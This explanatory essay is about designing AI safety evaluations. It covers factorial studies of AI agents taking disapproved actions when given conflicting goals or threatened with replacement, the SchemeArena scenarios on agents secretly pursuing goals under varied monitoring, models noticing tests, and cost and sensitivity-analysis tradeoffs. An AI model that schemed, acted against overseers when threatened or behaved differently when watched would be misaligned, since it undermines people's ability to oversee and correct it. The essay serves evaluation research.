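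Even that is a small sample of the possibilities. The 12 factors can combine in up to about 7.4 million ways, and the study averaged roughly 2,500 runs for each pairing of a model and a workplace. The researchers therefore chose the settings at random and fitted a formula to the results:

odds of a disapproved action = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂).

Here *b* sets the starting level for a particular model and workplace, and each *c* is the effect of one factor's setting. A change that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. Measuring effects this way lets researchers compare conditions where bad behaviour is rare with conditions where it is common.

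Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's wishes, had some of the largest effects. When either factor had a clear effect, it increased disapproved actions in 92% of cases. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. The strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. A team with limited runs could use results like these to decide which conditions to vary in its tests.

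The formula treats each factor's effect on the odds as separate, so it could miss two conditions that are dangerous only in combination. PRIM, the usual algorithm for scenario discovery, is designed to find such combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues have published their code and transcripts, so someone could try PRIM on their data.

Their study also shows how a search can mislead. At first they saw almost no disapproved actions, so they changed the workplaces until some appeared. Suppose researchers do this with a model threatened with replacement and then remove the threat. The bad behaviour will probably decrease even if the threat didn't cause it, because they tuned everything else to produce bad behaviour when the threat was present. The study's researchers call this *circular analysis* and reduced it by trying out their changes on randomly chosen settings and models. But they still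 don't know how well results from workplaces tuned this way apply to ordinary use, and some models noticed they were being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues say their design builds on Lynch and others (2025), who varied goal conflicts and threats to the AI in a similar way. They also report that their results are consistent with those of Sehwag and others (2025), who found that more pressure led to more misaligned actions.

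Later in 2026, Ruan, Nair and colleagues created 400 scenarios to study scheming, which is when an AI agent secretly pursues a goal that its users wouldn't want (*SchemeArena*). Each scenario has a harmless task that the agent can complete without scheming. Researchers can change four conditions one at a time: whether the agent has a long-term goal, how much pressure it is under, how strong the hints about pursuing the goal are, and whether anyone monitors its actions or reasoning. This is difficult to do with a collection of unrelated stories.

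Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it. That is a sensible way to find conditions worth studying, but it means the share of runs with scheming doesn't measure how often agents scheme in real use. A team planning tests would therefore be wrong to use that share as a probability.

Cost limits how many conditions a team can try. *CAFE* (2026) presents software for testing AI systems, though not specifically for safety. The software estimates the time and expense, then runs every combination of the chosen factors more than once, because an AI system can give different answers to the same input. If a run costs one cent, trying each of the 7.4 million combinations just once would cost about $74,000 for a single model and workplace. Most teams would need to test a sample of the combinations or vary fewer factors.

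Tests that need human participants are harder to run than tests that need only software. To find out whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen, a team has to recruit novices. An experiment with 81 combinations and 20 people in each would need 1,620 participants, and Ziosi and colleagues report that tests with representative numbers of people are uncommon. Search within a threat is therefore best suited to harms that an AI agent could cause largely by itself.

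The results can still help with the wider plan. If a team records how many hours of testing it takes to draw out a capability it knows a model has, it can estimate the halving time for that kind of threat. This would replace one of the guesses in the 80-hour example with a measurement, though only for capabilities like those the team has already found.

### A cheaper rival

A team could do most of the arithmetic in the 80-hour example on a spreadsheet. The team could start with the experts' average probabilities, choose the plan with the lowest expected harm, and then check how far the inputs would have to change before another plan did better. This is expected-harm ranking with a *sensitivity analysis*. Sarma and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses for influential models of AI progress, and they work for testing plans too.

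Suppose the experts' averages for the four threats are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose also that preparation takes no time, the halving time is 20 hours, and the signpost works half the time for every threat. The table shows how often the team would miss the real threat if either the averages are right or their order should have been reversed.

| Plan | Hours for each threat | Misses if the averages are right | Misses if the order is reversed |
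|---|---|---|---|
| All on the likeliest | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 63% | 91% |
| Best fixed split for these averages | 36, 28, 16, 0 | 44% | 68% |
| In proportion to probability | 32, 24, 16, 8 | 45% | 60% |
| Even split | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Reserve | 10 each, plus 40 held back | 44% | 44% |

Ranking the threats and testing only the top one is a poor use of the probabilities. Dividing the hours in proportion to the probabilities is nearly as good as the best fixed split if the averages are right, and much safer if they are wrong. If the only possibilities are that the averages are right or that their order is reversed, proportional hours beat an even split unless the chance of reversal is above about 33%.

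The reserve plan does about as well as the best fixed split without using any probabilities for the threats. But that result assumes the signpost works half the time, and that probability may have as little evidence behind it as the threat probabilities. RDM has no advantage over the spreadsheet here, because an ordinary decision analyst could include the reserve as an option.

Sensitivity analysis is weaker when analysts change only one input at a time. Suppose the team will accept at most a 30% chance of a miss and expects its signpost to work 90% of the time.

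| Signpost works | Halving time | Reserve plan misses | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 hours | 23% | Yes |
| 80% | 20 hours | 28% | Yes |
| 90% | 24 hours | 29% | Yes |
| 80% | 24 hours | 34% | No |

Each change looks harmless alone, but together they make the plan unacceptable. With two inputs, a small table is enough to show this. Ten inputs with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. Analysts would have to sample these and would probably want an algorithm to describe the failures, which is exploratory modelling even if they still call it sensitivity analysis.

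The main remaining difference is that a sensitivity analysis starts with a best estimate, which can discourage people from considering values far from it. Redesigning a plan after each failure, as analysts do in RDM, could also help a team think of holding a reserve, but the team could easily adopt this practice without the rest of RDM.

A full RDM study takes time, which may come out of testing. If the team spends 20 of its 80 hours on analysis, it has 60 left for testing. Even if the analysis leads it to adopt the reserve plan with a signpost that works half the time, it will miss the real threat about 52% of the time. It would have done slightly better by skipping the analysis and splitting all 80 hours evenly.

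If the team can use the same analysis for ten model releases, the 20 hours come to only two per release, and the reserve plan then misses about 45% of the time. But the team would have to check that the conditions in which the plan fails stay much the same from one release to the next, and repeat the analysis if they don't.
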